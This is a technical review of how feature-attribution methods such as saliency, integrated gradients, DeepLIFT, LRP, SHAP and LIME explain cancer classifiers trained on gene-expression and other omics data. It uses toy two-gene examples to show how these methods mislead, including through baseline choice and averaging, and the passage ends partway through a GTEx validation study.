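# Explaining cancer classifiers trained on molecular data: feature attribution, counterfactuals and where they mislead

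## Molecular cancer classifiers and what it means to explain one

A molecular cancer classifier is a computer program that uses measurements of the molecules in a tissue sample to assign the sample a category, such as healthy or cancerous, or the organ in which a cancer began. To build one, researchers give a machine learning algorithm many samples whose category they already know, and the algorithm adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the classifier's outputs match the known labels. Many recent classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the measurements through several layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Such a network can be accurate, but it may have millions of weights, and nobody can read the reason for a given output from them. People therefore call it a black box, and researchers use explanation methods to recover the reason, or at least a usable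 summary of it.

### What goes in

The most common input is gene expression, which is how much RNA a gene is producing. A cell copies a gene's DNA into RNA and often uses the RNA as the template for a protein. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), in *Gene Expression*, compares expression to an on/off switch combined with a volume control. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA, but a liver cell and a breast cell express different genes at different levels, so an expression profile carries information about both where a tissue came from and what has gone wrong in it. RNA sequencing yields one number for each of roughly 20,000 genes. Analysts usually take the logarithm of these numbers so that a few very active genes do not dominate the rest.

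DNA methylation is a chemical mark on DNA. It may turn a gene off, and changes in the pattern of marks can affect a person's risk of cancer, according to the *methylation* entry in the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) dictionary. The usual measurement, which *Unified imputation of missing data modalities and features in multi-omic data* uses, is the proportion of the signal at one DNA site that comes from methylated copies.

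A mutation profile records the DNA changes found in a tumour but not in the patient's healthy tissue. It can list whether each known cancer gene is mutated, or it can be a set of mutation counts. Salvadores, Mas-Ponte and Supek (2019), in *Passenger mutations accurately classify human tumors*, divided the chromosomes into 2,655 stretches of about a million DNA letters each and counted the mutations in each stretch.

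Laboratories also measure how many copies of each gene a tumour carries, the levels of its proteins, and the levels of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes after the cell has copied them. Measurements of thousands of molecules of one kind are called omics data, and a multi-omics study combines two or more kinds for the same patients. Each kind produces a table of numbers. In *MLOmics*, Yang, Kotoge and colleagues (2025) assembled such tables for 8,314 patients with 32 types of cancer. Each row is a feature, such as a gene, each column is one patient's sample, and the classifier receives one column at a time.

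### What comes out

The simplest task for a molecular cancer classifier is telling a tumour from normal tissue. Identifying the tissue of origin has a more obvious clinical use. Salvadores and colleagues point out that in about 3% of metastatic cancers (those that have already spread), the standard work-up fails to find where the disease started. The networks in *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) perform both tasks using RNA data. Other models estimate the course of the disease, such as Albaradei and colleagues' Meta-Cancer, which predicts metastasis from multi-omics data.

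Subtype classifiers divide a single type of cancer further. In breast cancer, the standard example, oncologists recognise five subtypes: luminal A, luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like. A test called PAM50 assigns a tumour to one of them from the expression of a fixed set of 50 genes. Some tools, such as *CUP-AI-Dx*, infer both the tissue of origin and the subtype.

How researchers obtain such labels limits what an explanation can reveal. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies. Fifty-seven predicted PAM50-type labels, all 57 gave the model gene expression, and none reported leaving out the PAM50 genes or close substitutes for them. A network trained this way can partly reconstruct the test that produced its labels. If an explanation then ranks PAM50 genes highest,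 it may describe the network accurately but add little to what oncologists already knew about breast cancer.

In all these tasks, the classifier outputs a score for each category, and the scores usually add up to 1. An explanation accounts for one of those scores.

### Where the data come from, and their shape

Most of the models learn from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that the US institutes NCI and NHGRI began in 2006. According to NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*, it covers more than 20,000 samples of primary cancers and matched normal tissue, from 33 types of cancer. Of the 70 breast cancer studies that Pilodiya and colleagues reviewed, 62 used the same TCGA breast collection, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among studies that used independent data.

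Normal tissue is scarcer in TCGA, which set out to collect only "some number" of normal samples, from the same part of the body as the tumour but usually from a different person. Researchers who want more turn to the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), which gathers tissue without disease from people who have died. *The GTEx Consortium atlas of genetic regulatory effects across human tissues* (GTEx Consortium, 2020) describes 17,382 RNA samples from 838 donors, two thirds of them men, covering 52 tissues and two cell lines. When a classifier is trained to separate TCGA tumours from GTEx tissue, its training data therefore include differences in donors and laboratory handling as well as differences due to cancer.

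Both collections are large by medical standards, but the number of patients with any one cancer is small next to the number of genes. The four TCGA expression datasets in *Comparison of cancer subtype identification methods combined with feature selection methods* are typical:

| Cancer | Samples | Genes | Genes per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 173 | 19,940 | 115 |
| Glioblastoma (brain) | 528 | 12,042 | 23 |
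| Breast | 671 | 20,249 | 30 |
| Colon | 260 | 17,261 | 66 |

Adding more kinds of omics data makes the imbalance worse, since fewer patients have every measurement. One study in the review by Pilodiya and colleagues combined three kinds and had 104 complete cases left.

The imbalance matters for explanation because it leaves the model underdetermined. A simple model with one weight per gene would have 20,249 weights to fit for breast cancer using data from 671 patients, and in general infinitely many combinations of weights will reproduce the training labels exactly. Some of these combinations rely on different genes from others, and which one training produces depends partly on the designer's choices and partly on chance. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, call this the "small data" problem and note that black-box models need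 larger samples before they outperform simpler ones on this kind of tabular data. However, Yang and colleagues found deep networks more precise overall than the traditional methods on their own benchmark, which helps explain why researchers keep building them.

Gene expression levels also rise and fall together. The products of many genes regulate other genes, as NHGRI notes, so one active regulator can raise the expression of a whole set at once. A tumour sample that contains more immune cells will also have higher readings for all the genes those cells use. When two genes carry nearly the same information, a classifier can use either. *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, a study of networks trained to identify a tissue from its gene expression, points out that a network might pick one of the pair and ignore the other, or use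 both and dilute the credit each receives. In both cases, a gene's score may be a poor guide to its biological importance.

### Why people want explanations

Researchers explain a classifier partly to check it. A classifier can do well on test samples by fitting an artefact of the data, and *Critical assessment in the age of AI* argues that an interpretable model gives a sounder basis for expecting good results on new data. Researchers also hope to find biomarkers, which are measurable signs that help diagnose a disease, predict its course or choose a treatment. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* gives the example of a model for predicting which melanoma patients respond to immunotherapy. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, traced the model's predictions to the immune cells around the tumour and to measures of mutation.

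Hussein, Prasad and Braytee (2024) argue in *Explainable AI Methods for Multi-Omics Analysis* that a doctor who cannot see how a model reached its answer cannot explain the resulting recommendation to a patient and will have difficulty catching errors.

Someone checking a model wants to know what it does, including its faults. Someone looking for biomarkers wants facts about tumours and isn't particularly interested in the model. A clinician wants an account of one person's result, which Hussein and colleagues call a local explanation, as opposed to a global explanation of the model's overall behaviour. A common way to build a global explanation from local ones is to average the absolute value of each gene's local scores over all patients. This average can hide genes that matter for only a few patients. A gene that scores 0.4 in five patients out of 500 and zero in the rest averages 0.004,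 so it ranks below a gene that scores 0.01 in every patient, even though it may have determined the model's output for those five.

### Faithful, stable, true

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about cancer. The obvious test is to change a gene's value and measure how much the output changes.

Vo and Le (2026), in *Toward trustworthy artificial intelligence in multi-omics*, define stability as consistency under minor, non-biological changes, such as a slightly different set of patients, another way of preparing the data, or different random starting weights. They distinguish it from reproducibility, which requires only that identical conditions give identical results.

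Saying that a highlighted gene is involved in the cancer can mean several things. In *Beyond XAI*, Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy (2026) distinguish a gene whose link with the disease recurs in independent samples, a gene whose disruption changes the disease, and a gene that is useful to measure or to target with a drug. Each claim needs evidence from outside the model. In their view, attribution mainly addresses the earlier question of whether the gene contributed to the prediction.

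The mutations that best predict a cancer's type may not be the ones that cause it. Salvadores and colleagues compared driver mutations, which make a tumour grow, with passenger mutations, which accumulate without helping it grow. In a test with 18 types of cancer, classifiers identified the right type for 36% of patients using drivers and 92% using passengers. Passengers work well because they reflect what damaged the DNA; melanomas, for instance, carry a very high proportion of one kind of change that ultraviolet light produces. An explanation that highlighted these features would identify real properties of the tumour that do not drive its growth.

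Faithfulness to the model and biological truth can conflict. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by simulating a drug response that depended on genes they had chosen. They took real RNA measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and set the response to the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a linear model that keeps few genes, and ranked the genes with two versions of one attribution method. The version that also credits genes correlated with those in the model recovered more of the 40 than the version that credits only the genes the model uses. The stricter version did much better on a model of loan defaults, where the aim was to find the inputs that changed the model's own output.

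The answers can differ for a single gene. Suppose a woman has a liver tumour that spread from elsewhere in her body, and a classifier trained on gene expression gives "breast" a score of 0.90. An attribution method ranks one gene, G, first. When an analyst replaces her value for G with the average over all patients and runs the classifier again, the score falls to 0.55, a larger drop than for any other gene, so the explanation is faithful. The analyst then trains the classifier ten more times from different random starting weights. All ten versions still answer "breast", but G is among the top ten genes in only three of them. In the other seven, its place is taken by H, a gene that the same regulator switches on, so the explanation is unstable. Finally, a laboratory silences G and H separately in breast cancer cells. The cells stop dividing without H but are unaffected by the loss of G. G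 may still be a useful marker of breast tissue, but it does not drive the disease.

If every breast sample in the training data had come from one hospital whose storage method raised the reading for G, all the retrained classifiers might have relied on G. The explanations would then have been faithful and stable, even though G had nothing to do with cancer.

Researchers seldom test the first two properties in published work. Of the 59 studies in the review by Pilodiya and colleagues that trained a model on known labels, 22 applied an attribution or feature-importance method after training, and just one explicitly tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust. Researchers often rely on biological plausibility instead. In *GCOA-Net*, a breast cancer classifier, the highest-scoring features included signals related to ESR1 and ERBB2, two genes long linked to breast cancer,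 and its developers concluded that the model does not rely on spurious correlates. This inference is weak because both genes belong to the PAM50 set, so a model that reconstructs its own labels would rank them highly. Familiar genes at the top of a list also do not rule out artefacts lower down.

Defenders of attribution hold that it finds real cancer biology when researchers choose a suitable method and test it, as in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* for models of cancer survival. Advocates of counterfactual explanations think that ranking genes addresses the wrong question, and that clinicians would learn more by asking which changes to the input would change the prediction, as in *Integrating Multi-Omics and Medical Imaging in Artificial Intelligence-Based Cancer Research*. Sceptics doubt that either approach can identify biomarkers from a black-box model because, as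 Selby and colleagues warn, explanation scores may lack a clear or robust biological meaning.

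## How feature-attribution scores are calculated

A feature-attribution method takes a trained classifier and one patient's measurements and returns a number for each gene. The number represents the gene's share of the classifier's output, but that share can reasonably be defined in more than one way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method depends on assumptions and that a score is meaningful only relative to them.

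In the formulas below, f is the classifier's output for one category, x is the patient's list of measurements, and xᵢ is her value for gene i. Most methods also need a baseline, x′, a second list of measurements to compare with hers. It may be all zeros, the average patient's values or the values from a sample of healthy tissue.

A made-up classifier with two genes is enough to show how the methods work. It reads the expression of genes a and b, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

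f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

The classifier adds the two gene values, a and b, and caps the output at 1. An output of at least 0.5 means "tumour". The patient has a = 1 and b = 1, so the sum is 2, the cap reduces the output to 1, and the classifier classifies the sample as a tumour. Either gene alone would have produced the same output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to show where simple methods fail. Real networks have the same problem because they contain many units that saturate, which means their output stops changing beyond some point.

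### The gradient

Saliency, the simplest score, is the slope of the output with respect to one gene:

saliencyᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at the patient's own values

A gene's saliency score is the rate at which the model's output would change if that gene's reading changed slightly. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, this rate is the gene's weight. In a deep network it differs from patient to patient, but saliency still takes little compute because one backward pass gives a patient's rates for all 20,000 genes.

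For the patient with a = b = 1, the gradient is 0 for both genes. If a drops from 1 to 0.9, the sum drops from 2 to 1.9 and the output stays capped at 1. The zero gradients correctly describe the effect of a slight change, but they are useless as a measure of what produced the output, since the two genes are the classifier's only inputs. A second patient with a = b = 0.2 has a gradient of 1 for each gene, even though her output is only 0.4, too low for "tumour".

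Deleting a gene, by setting its value to 0, is a much larger change, but here it gives the same result. The output is still 1 if either a or b is deleted alone, and falls to 0 only if both are deleted. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that methods that perturb one input at a time can underrate saturated inputs in this way.

Some analysts multiply the gradient by the patient's value for the gene. That doesn't help with saturation, since a gradient of 0 still gives a score of 0, and it can also make the score jump when the value barely changes. Suppose a gene adds nothing to a classifier's output until its reading passes 10, and then adds the excess over 10. At a reading of 10.01, the gene adds 0.01 to the output, but gradient times input gives it a score of 10.01. At 9.99, the score is 0.

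### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by measuring the slope at many points. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline to the patient, with all genes changing together, and accumulates each gene's slope on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

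Here α is the fraction of the line covered, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The integral is the gene's average slope along the line, and the factor in front of it is the change in the gene's value from baseline to patient.

With a baseline of a = b = 0, the sum reaches 1 halfway along the line, at a = b = 0.5, and the cap takes effect. Each gene's slope is therefore 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which averages 0.5. Each gene's value changes by 1 along the line, so its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

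The two scores add up to 1, which is the patient's output minus the baseline's output. This property, completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states it as

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where φᵢ is the score of gene i and d is the number of genes. Completeness is what gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.5 credits the gene with 0.5 of the rise in output between baseline and patient, and a score of −0.2 would mean that the gene held the output down by that amount. Gradients have no such interpretation. In the example they add up to 0 while the output rises by 1, so they leave the whole rise unexplained.

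Completeness also helps check the arithmetic, because a computer usually approximates the integral by averaging the slope at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate it within 5%, and they recommend adding points if the scores don't sum to the right total. But a correct total doesn't show that the division among genes is sensible, since a rule that gave the entire difference to the alphabetically first gene would also satisfy completeness.

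### Passing scores back through the layers

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, runs the network on the baseline and on the patient and records how much every internal unit changed. It then works backwards from the output. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function to a single input, the basic version of DeepLIFT replaces the slope with a ratio of changes, called a multiplier:

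m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

To score a gene, the method multiplies these ratios along each route from the gene to the output, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the change in the gene's value.

The two-gene classifier can be written with one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − a − b), and an output f = 1 − h. On the zero baseline, 1 − a − b equals 1, so h is 1 and f is 0. For the patient it equals −1, so h is 0 and f is 1. The hidden unit's input has fallen by 2 and its output by 1, so DeepLIFT gives it a multiplier of 0.5. The ordinary slope at that point is 0, so the gradient method gives both genes a score of 0. The weights into and out of the hidden unit are both −1, so each gene's overall multiplier is −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5. Each gene has changed by 1 and therefore scores 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients. DeepLIFT also satisfies completeness,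 and it needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is a little older. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it for image classifiers. The output itself is the starting stock of "relevance", and each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they fed into it:

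R(i ← k) = R(k) × zᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼwⱼₖ

R(k) is the relevance of the upper unit k, zᵢ is the activity of the lower unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all the units that feed k. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer until it reaches the genes. Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy this conservation rule, including an implausible one in which every input gets the same sign as the prediction.

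LRP has no explicit baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe it as equivalent to DeepLIFT with every unit's baseline activity fixed at zero. This matters in the two-gene network. The hidden unit's activity is 0 for the patient, so no relevance passes through it, and both genes score 0. (This is the result under the version in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, which ignores constant terms and adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

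Subtracting the hidden unit max(0, a + b − 1) from another, max(0, a + b), gives the same classifier. The output is identical for every patient, but LRP gives each gene 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a basic fault for a method to give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. They constructed a pair of equivalent networks for which DeepLIFT's scores also differ. They argue that this matters in practice because training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by using only the slopes of the overall function.

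With any of these methods, the analyst must also choose which number to explain. Most classifiers convert a raw score for each category into final scores that add up to 1, and this step saturates as well. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two inputs and a final score that levels off at 1. When the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the first input's share of the final score is 0.5. When both are 100, its share is only 0.25, even though its raw contribution has doubled. They therefore recommend explaining the raw score. *XOmiVAE* (Withnell, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) follows this advice for a network that classifies tumours from the expression of 58,043 genes, including some that do not code for proteins. Its attributions add up to a difference in raw scores, so they are not percentage points of probability.

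### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a classifier, the genes are the players and the output is the payoff. Start from the baseline, switch the genes to the patient's values one at a time, and note how much the output moves at each switch. A gene's contribution depends on which genes went before it, so its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the standard formula:

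φᵢ = Σ over all S of (s! (d − s − 1)! / d!) × (v(S plus i) − v(S))

S is a set of genes that leaves out gene i, and s is the number of genes in it. v(S) is the classifier's output when the genes in S have the patient's values and all other genes have their baseline values. The first bracket is the proportion of gene orderings in which exactly the genes in S come before i. The second is what gene i adds to the output when it joins S.

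In the two-gene classifier, a and b can be added in only two orders. In each order, the first gene raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets 1, while the second adds nothing and gets 0. Each gene's average over the two orders is 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee named their family of methods SHAP and justified it with a theorem showing that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The first is essentially completeness. The second is that an input missing from the sample scores zero. The third is that a gene's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the gene adds at least as much to the output as before in every combination of inputs.

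These conditions are reasonable, but the theorem assumes that v(S) is already defined. A network trained on 20,000 genes cannot run on only 12 of them, so the analyst has to choose values for the rest. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe analysts using a fixed baseline or averaging over many replacement values. The two common ways of drawing those replacements divide credit differently when genes are correlated. Each choice produces its own set of Shapley values, and every set satisfies the theorem's conditions.

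Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness theorem, with different conditions from the one for Shapley values, and the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(a, b), which is high only when both inputs are high, with a = 1, b = 3 and a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, the input that limits the output, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

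Even when the methods agree, equal scores can hide important differences between classifiers. For a patient with a = b = 1 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give both genes 0.5 in each of these three:

| Classifier | Score of each gene | Output without a | Output without a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b): either gene is enough | 0.5 | 1 (tumour) | 0 |
| (a + b)/2: each gene adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 (just a tumour) | 0 |
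| a × b: both genes are necessary | 0.5 | 0 (no tumour) | 0 |

So a score of 0.5 doesn't show what the classifier would output if one gene were no longer expressed. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) proposes additional scores for pairs of genes, which would distinguish the three classifiers. These scores are based on the joint effect of two genes minus the sum of their separate effects, which is −1 for the first classifier, 0 for the second and 1 for the third. However, 20,000 genes form almost 200 million pairs.

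### Why 20,000 genes rule out an exact calculation

The Shapley formula requires the classifier's output for every possible set of genes. Two genes make four sets, 20 make about a million, and 20,000 make 2 to the power of 20,000, a number with 6,021 digits. Cutting the input to the 2,000 genes that *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* used still leaves a 603-digit number of sets. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact method that works for every model is unlikely to exist.

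Shapley values are easier to calculate for some kinds of model. In a linear model, a gene's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value for that gene and the average, at least when the replacement values ignore correlations. *Explainable AI for Trees* provides a fast algorithm for calculating exact Shapley values in models made of decision trees. For ordinary deep networks, researchers estimate them.

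The most direct way to estimate the scores is to sample orders at random. Each order involves switching all the genes one by one, which takes about 20,000 runs of the network, so 1,000 orders take 20 million runs for one patient and one baseline. The result also varies with the orders drawn. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared estimators of this kind on datasets with 10, 79 and 280 features. When they added 100 features with no effect on the model to the smallest dataset, the estimates took longer to settle. Expression data have far more features than any of those datasets, perhaps including thousands of genes that a classifier barely uses.

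### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, imitates the classifier near one patient with a model simple enough to read. In the version relevant here, the program makes many altered copies of the patient's sample, each with some genes switched to a reference value, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

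choose g to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies z, π(z) is the weight of copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the number of genes in g small. The coefficients of g are the scores.

In the two-gene example there are only four possible copies, with outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, each gene gets a coefficient of 0.5. If every switched-off gene halves a copy's weight, each gene gets 0.33, and the coefficients no longer add up to the full difference of 1. Concentrating the weight further on the original sample pushes both coefficients towards 0, which was also the value of the gradient. The user has to choose the weighting, and random sampling adds more variation, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

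Lundberg and Lee found that one particular weighting, without a penalty, turns LIME's coefficients into Shapley values. For a copy in which s of the d genes keep the patient's values, the weight is

π = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s genes out of d. Copies with nearly all or nearly none of the patient's values count most. This is KernelSHAP. In practice it uses a random sample of copies, and it works with any classifier. With 20,000 genes, though, the regression has 20,000 unknowns, so it needs at least that many copies to pin them down. A penalty reduces the number, at the price of biased scores.

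### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids most of this work by using the network's internal structure. It applies DeepLIFT's backward pass with a set of real samples as baselines, often patients from the training data, and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee's derivation assumes that the genes are independent of one another and that the network is approximately linear. Neither assumption holds for a deep network trained on gene expression, so the scores are approximate. Chen, Covert and colleagues class DeepSHAP as biased but free of random variation, meaning that with a fixed set of baselines it returns the same scores every time, and running it for longer doesn't remove the error.

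GradientSHAP does something similar with integrated gradients. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, give the formula behind it, which they call expected gradients:

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

For each term in the average, the program draws a random baseline x′ from the data and a random α between 0 and 1. It then measures the slope at the point α picks on the line set by x′. More repetitions bring the scores closer to averaged integrated gradients. Despite the method's name, averaged integrated gradients need not equal Shapley values, as the min(a, b) example showed.

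When there are many baselines, completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output for the patient minus its average output over the baselines.

### What the baseline decides

Moving the baseline in the two-gene example from a = b = 0 to a = b = 0.5 lowers both genes' scores from 0.5 to 0, even though the patient and the classifier stay the same. The output at the new baseline is already 1, the same as the patient's, so there is no difference to divide between the genes. The slopes are 0 all the way from baseline to patient, and switching either gene from 0.5 to 1 has no effect on the output.

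| Baseline (a, b) | Output at baseline | Difference to divide | Integrated gradients (a, b) | Shapley values (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With the baseline at a = 0 and b = 0.5, the methods give different scores even for this simple function. Integrated gradients gives gene a twice as much credit as gene b because a's value changes twice as much from the baseline. Shapley values give the two genes equal credit because switching either one alone is enough to reach the cap.

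An analyst can easily choose the baseline in the last row by accident. Suppose half of a cohort is healthy, with both genes at 0, and the other half has tumours, with both genes at 1. The cohort mean is a = b = 0.5. No one in the cohort has these values, and the classifier calls them a tumour. An analyst who uses the mean as the baseline will find that neither gene matters. Averaging the scores over individual members of the cohort, as DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP do, gives 0.25 for each gene, because each scores 0.5 against the healthy members and 0 against those with tumours. Using only the healthy members gives 0.5.

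Only 407 of the 9,081 TCGA samples that Withnell and colleagues used were normal tissue, so the mean of those samples is close to an average tumour. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* used the training mean as the baseline for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, in survival models that each covered one cancer. Those scores reflect how a patient differs from the average patient with the same cancer. A gene that is equally overactive in all these patients will score near zero, however much it matters to the disease.

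No living tissue has zero expression of every gene, so the network's output at an all-zero baseline may be arbitrary. Also, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values with a single baseline all score a gene by the effect of its difference from the baseline, so a gene whose value equals the baseline always scores exactly 0. If a tumour has switched a gene off completely, that gene scores 0 even when its lack of expression is the reason the classifier predicted "tumour". Erion and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where black pixels never appear important if the baseline is black.

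Zero doesn't always mean "no expression" either. Many researchers rescale each gene so that its average is 0, which makes an all-zero baseline the cohort mean. Chen, Covert and colleagues use a small linear model that includes a person's sex to show how arbitrary a zero baseline can be. Being male scores 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to make identical predictions.

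Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Gene expression has no obvious equivalent. Shrikumar and colleagues more usefully suggest that analysts ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Withnell and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. They explained their network's breast cancer predictions with DeepSHAP twice, first using random training samples as the baseline and then using normal breast tissue. Only 25 of the top 50 genes were the same. Against random samples, most of which come from other organs, a gene can rank highly because it is typical of breast tissue. The top gene, *SCGB2A2*, codes for a protein that is highly specific to the breast. Against normal breast tissue, genes of that kind rank lower and genes that change in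 cancer rank higher. Both comparisons are sensible, but a reader who sees only one of the lists, titled "most important genes for breast cancer", cannot tell which baseline was used.

### From single patients to a ranking

Most published gene lists describe a whole cohort, and they usually rest on the average of absolute local scores already mentioned. For n patients it is

global scoreᵢ = (|φᵢ(1)| + |φᵢ(2)| + … + |φᵢ(n)|) / n

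The bars mean that the sign is dropped. Withnell and colleagues did this within each tumour type so that positive and negative scores would not cancel out. As a result, the global score does not show whether a gene raises or lowers the output. A gene that adds 0.3 to the output in every patient gets the same global score as one that adds 0.3 in half of them and subtracts 0.3 in the rest.

Averaging scores across patients also hides genes that matter for only a few of them, because the average combines how strongly a gene affects the prediction with how often it does. For example, a gene that distinguishes a rare subtype might score 0.9 in the 5% of patients with that subtype and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.045, so it ranks below a gene that scores 0.05 in every patient.

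*Explainable AI for Trees* recommends plotting every patient's score as a dot, with one row of dots per gene. In a model of the risk of death, these plots had long tails because some medical measurements had little importance on average but a very large effect for a few people. A table can preserve the same information by listing the percentage of patients whose score for a gene passes some threshold, and the typical size of those scores. Separate averages for each known subtype also help, though not with subtypes not yet identified.

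Combining lists across cancers can lose even more information. Withnell and colleagues looked for the genes most important to their network overall by adding up each gene's rank across the 33 tumour types and taking the genes with the lowest totals. A gene that ranks first for one cancer and 20,000th for the other 32 totals 640,001. A gene that ranks 5,000th for all of them totals 165,000, so it ranks far higher overall, although it is not near the top for any cancer.

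Permutation importance produces a global score without calculating local ones first. The analyst shuffles one gene's values among the patients and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. In the cohort that is half healthy (0, 0) and half tumours (1, 1), the two-gene classifier starts with an accuracy of 100%. Shuffling a gives about half of the healthy people a value of 1, and the classifier then wrongly reports tumours in them. The tumour patients still have b = 1, so their results stay correct, and accuracy drops to about 75%. Shuffling b has the same effect, so both genes score as important, but only because of errors in the healthy half of the cohort.

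Unlike the other scores, permutation importance measures how much a gene contributes to a model's accuracy, so it requires the true labels. It does not measure a gene's importance for any single patient. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* shuffled each gene five times and averaged the fall in the concordance index, which is roughly the proportion of patient pairs that a model places in the correct order of survival. Shuffling one gene may reduce performance only slightly if other genes carry the same information. The score also applies only to the model being tested. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher (2018) points out that a variable may be important to one accurate model but not to another, and proposes reporting the range of importance across all the models that predict well.

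## The case that attribution finds real cancer biology

Advocates of attribution accept that a score primarily describes a model, but they expect an accurate model to have learned something true about tissue, and a good attribution method to reveal it. If they are right, the highlighted genes should differ between the categories, carry much of the information needed for the prediction, and be highlighted again in new patients, and interfering with those genes in the laboratory should affect cancer cells. Researchers have tested all of these expectations, some more strictly than others.

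### A trial run on normal tissue

*Verifying explainability of a deep learning tissue classifier trained on RNA-seq data* (Yap, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) used healthy tissue, where biologists already know a good deal about which genes are typical of which organ. The researchers took 16,651 GTEx samples from 47 tissues, set aside 50 samples of each tissue for testing, and trained a convolutional network on the expression of 18,884 genes. Convolutional networks usually process images, so the researchers arranged each sample's genes in a square grid. The network's average F1 score on the test samples was 96.1%. The F1 score combines the share of a tissue's samples that the network finds with the share of its answers for that tissue that are correct.

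They then calculated GradientSHAP scores for the test samples, after finding DeepSHAP impractical with so many genes. For each tissue, they ranked the genes by their median score over the correctly classified samples and kept the top 103. They chose this cut-off for convenience, because it made about half of the 4,841 entries in the 47 lists distinct genes. This left 2,423 "SHAP genes".

Yap and colleagues used edgeR, a standard statistical program, to compare each tissue in the GTEx data with all the others. They kept the genes that passed a significance test and whose expression differed more than sixteenfold. Pooling the 47 comparisons gave 7,854 genes, including 2,389 (98.6%) of the 2,423 SHAP genes. A random selection of 2,423 genes would have produced about 1,008 matches, because the pooled list contains 42% of all the genes in the study. The agreement is far better than chance, but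 the size of the pooled list makes it less remarkable than 98.6% sounds.

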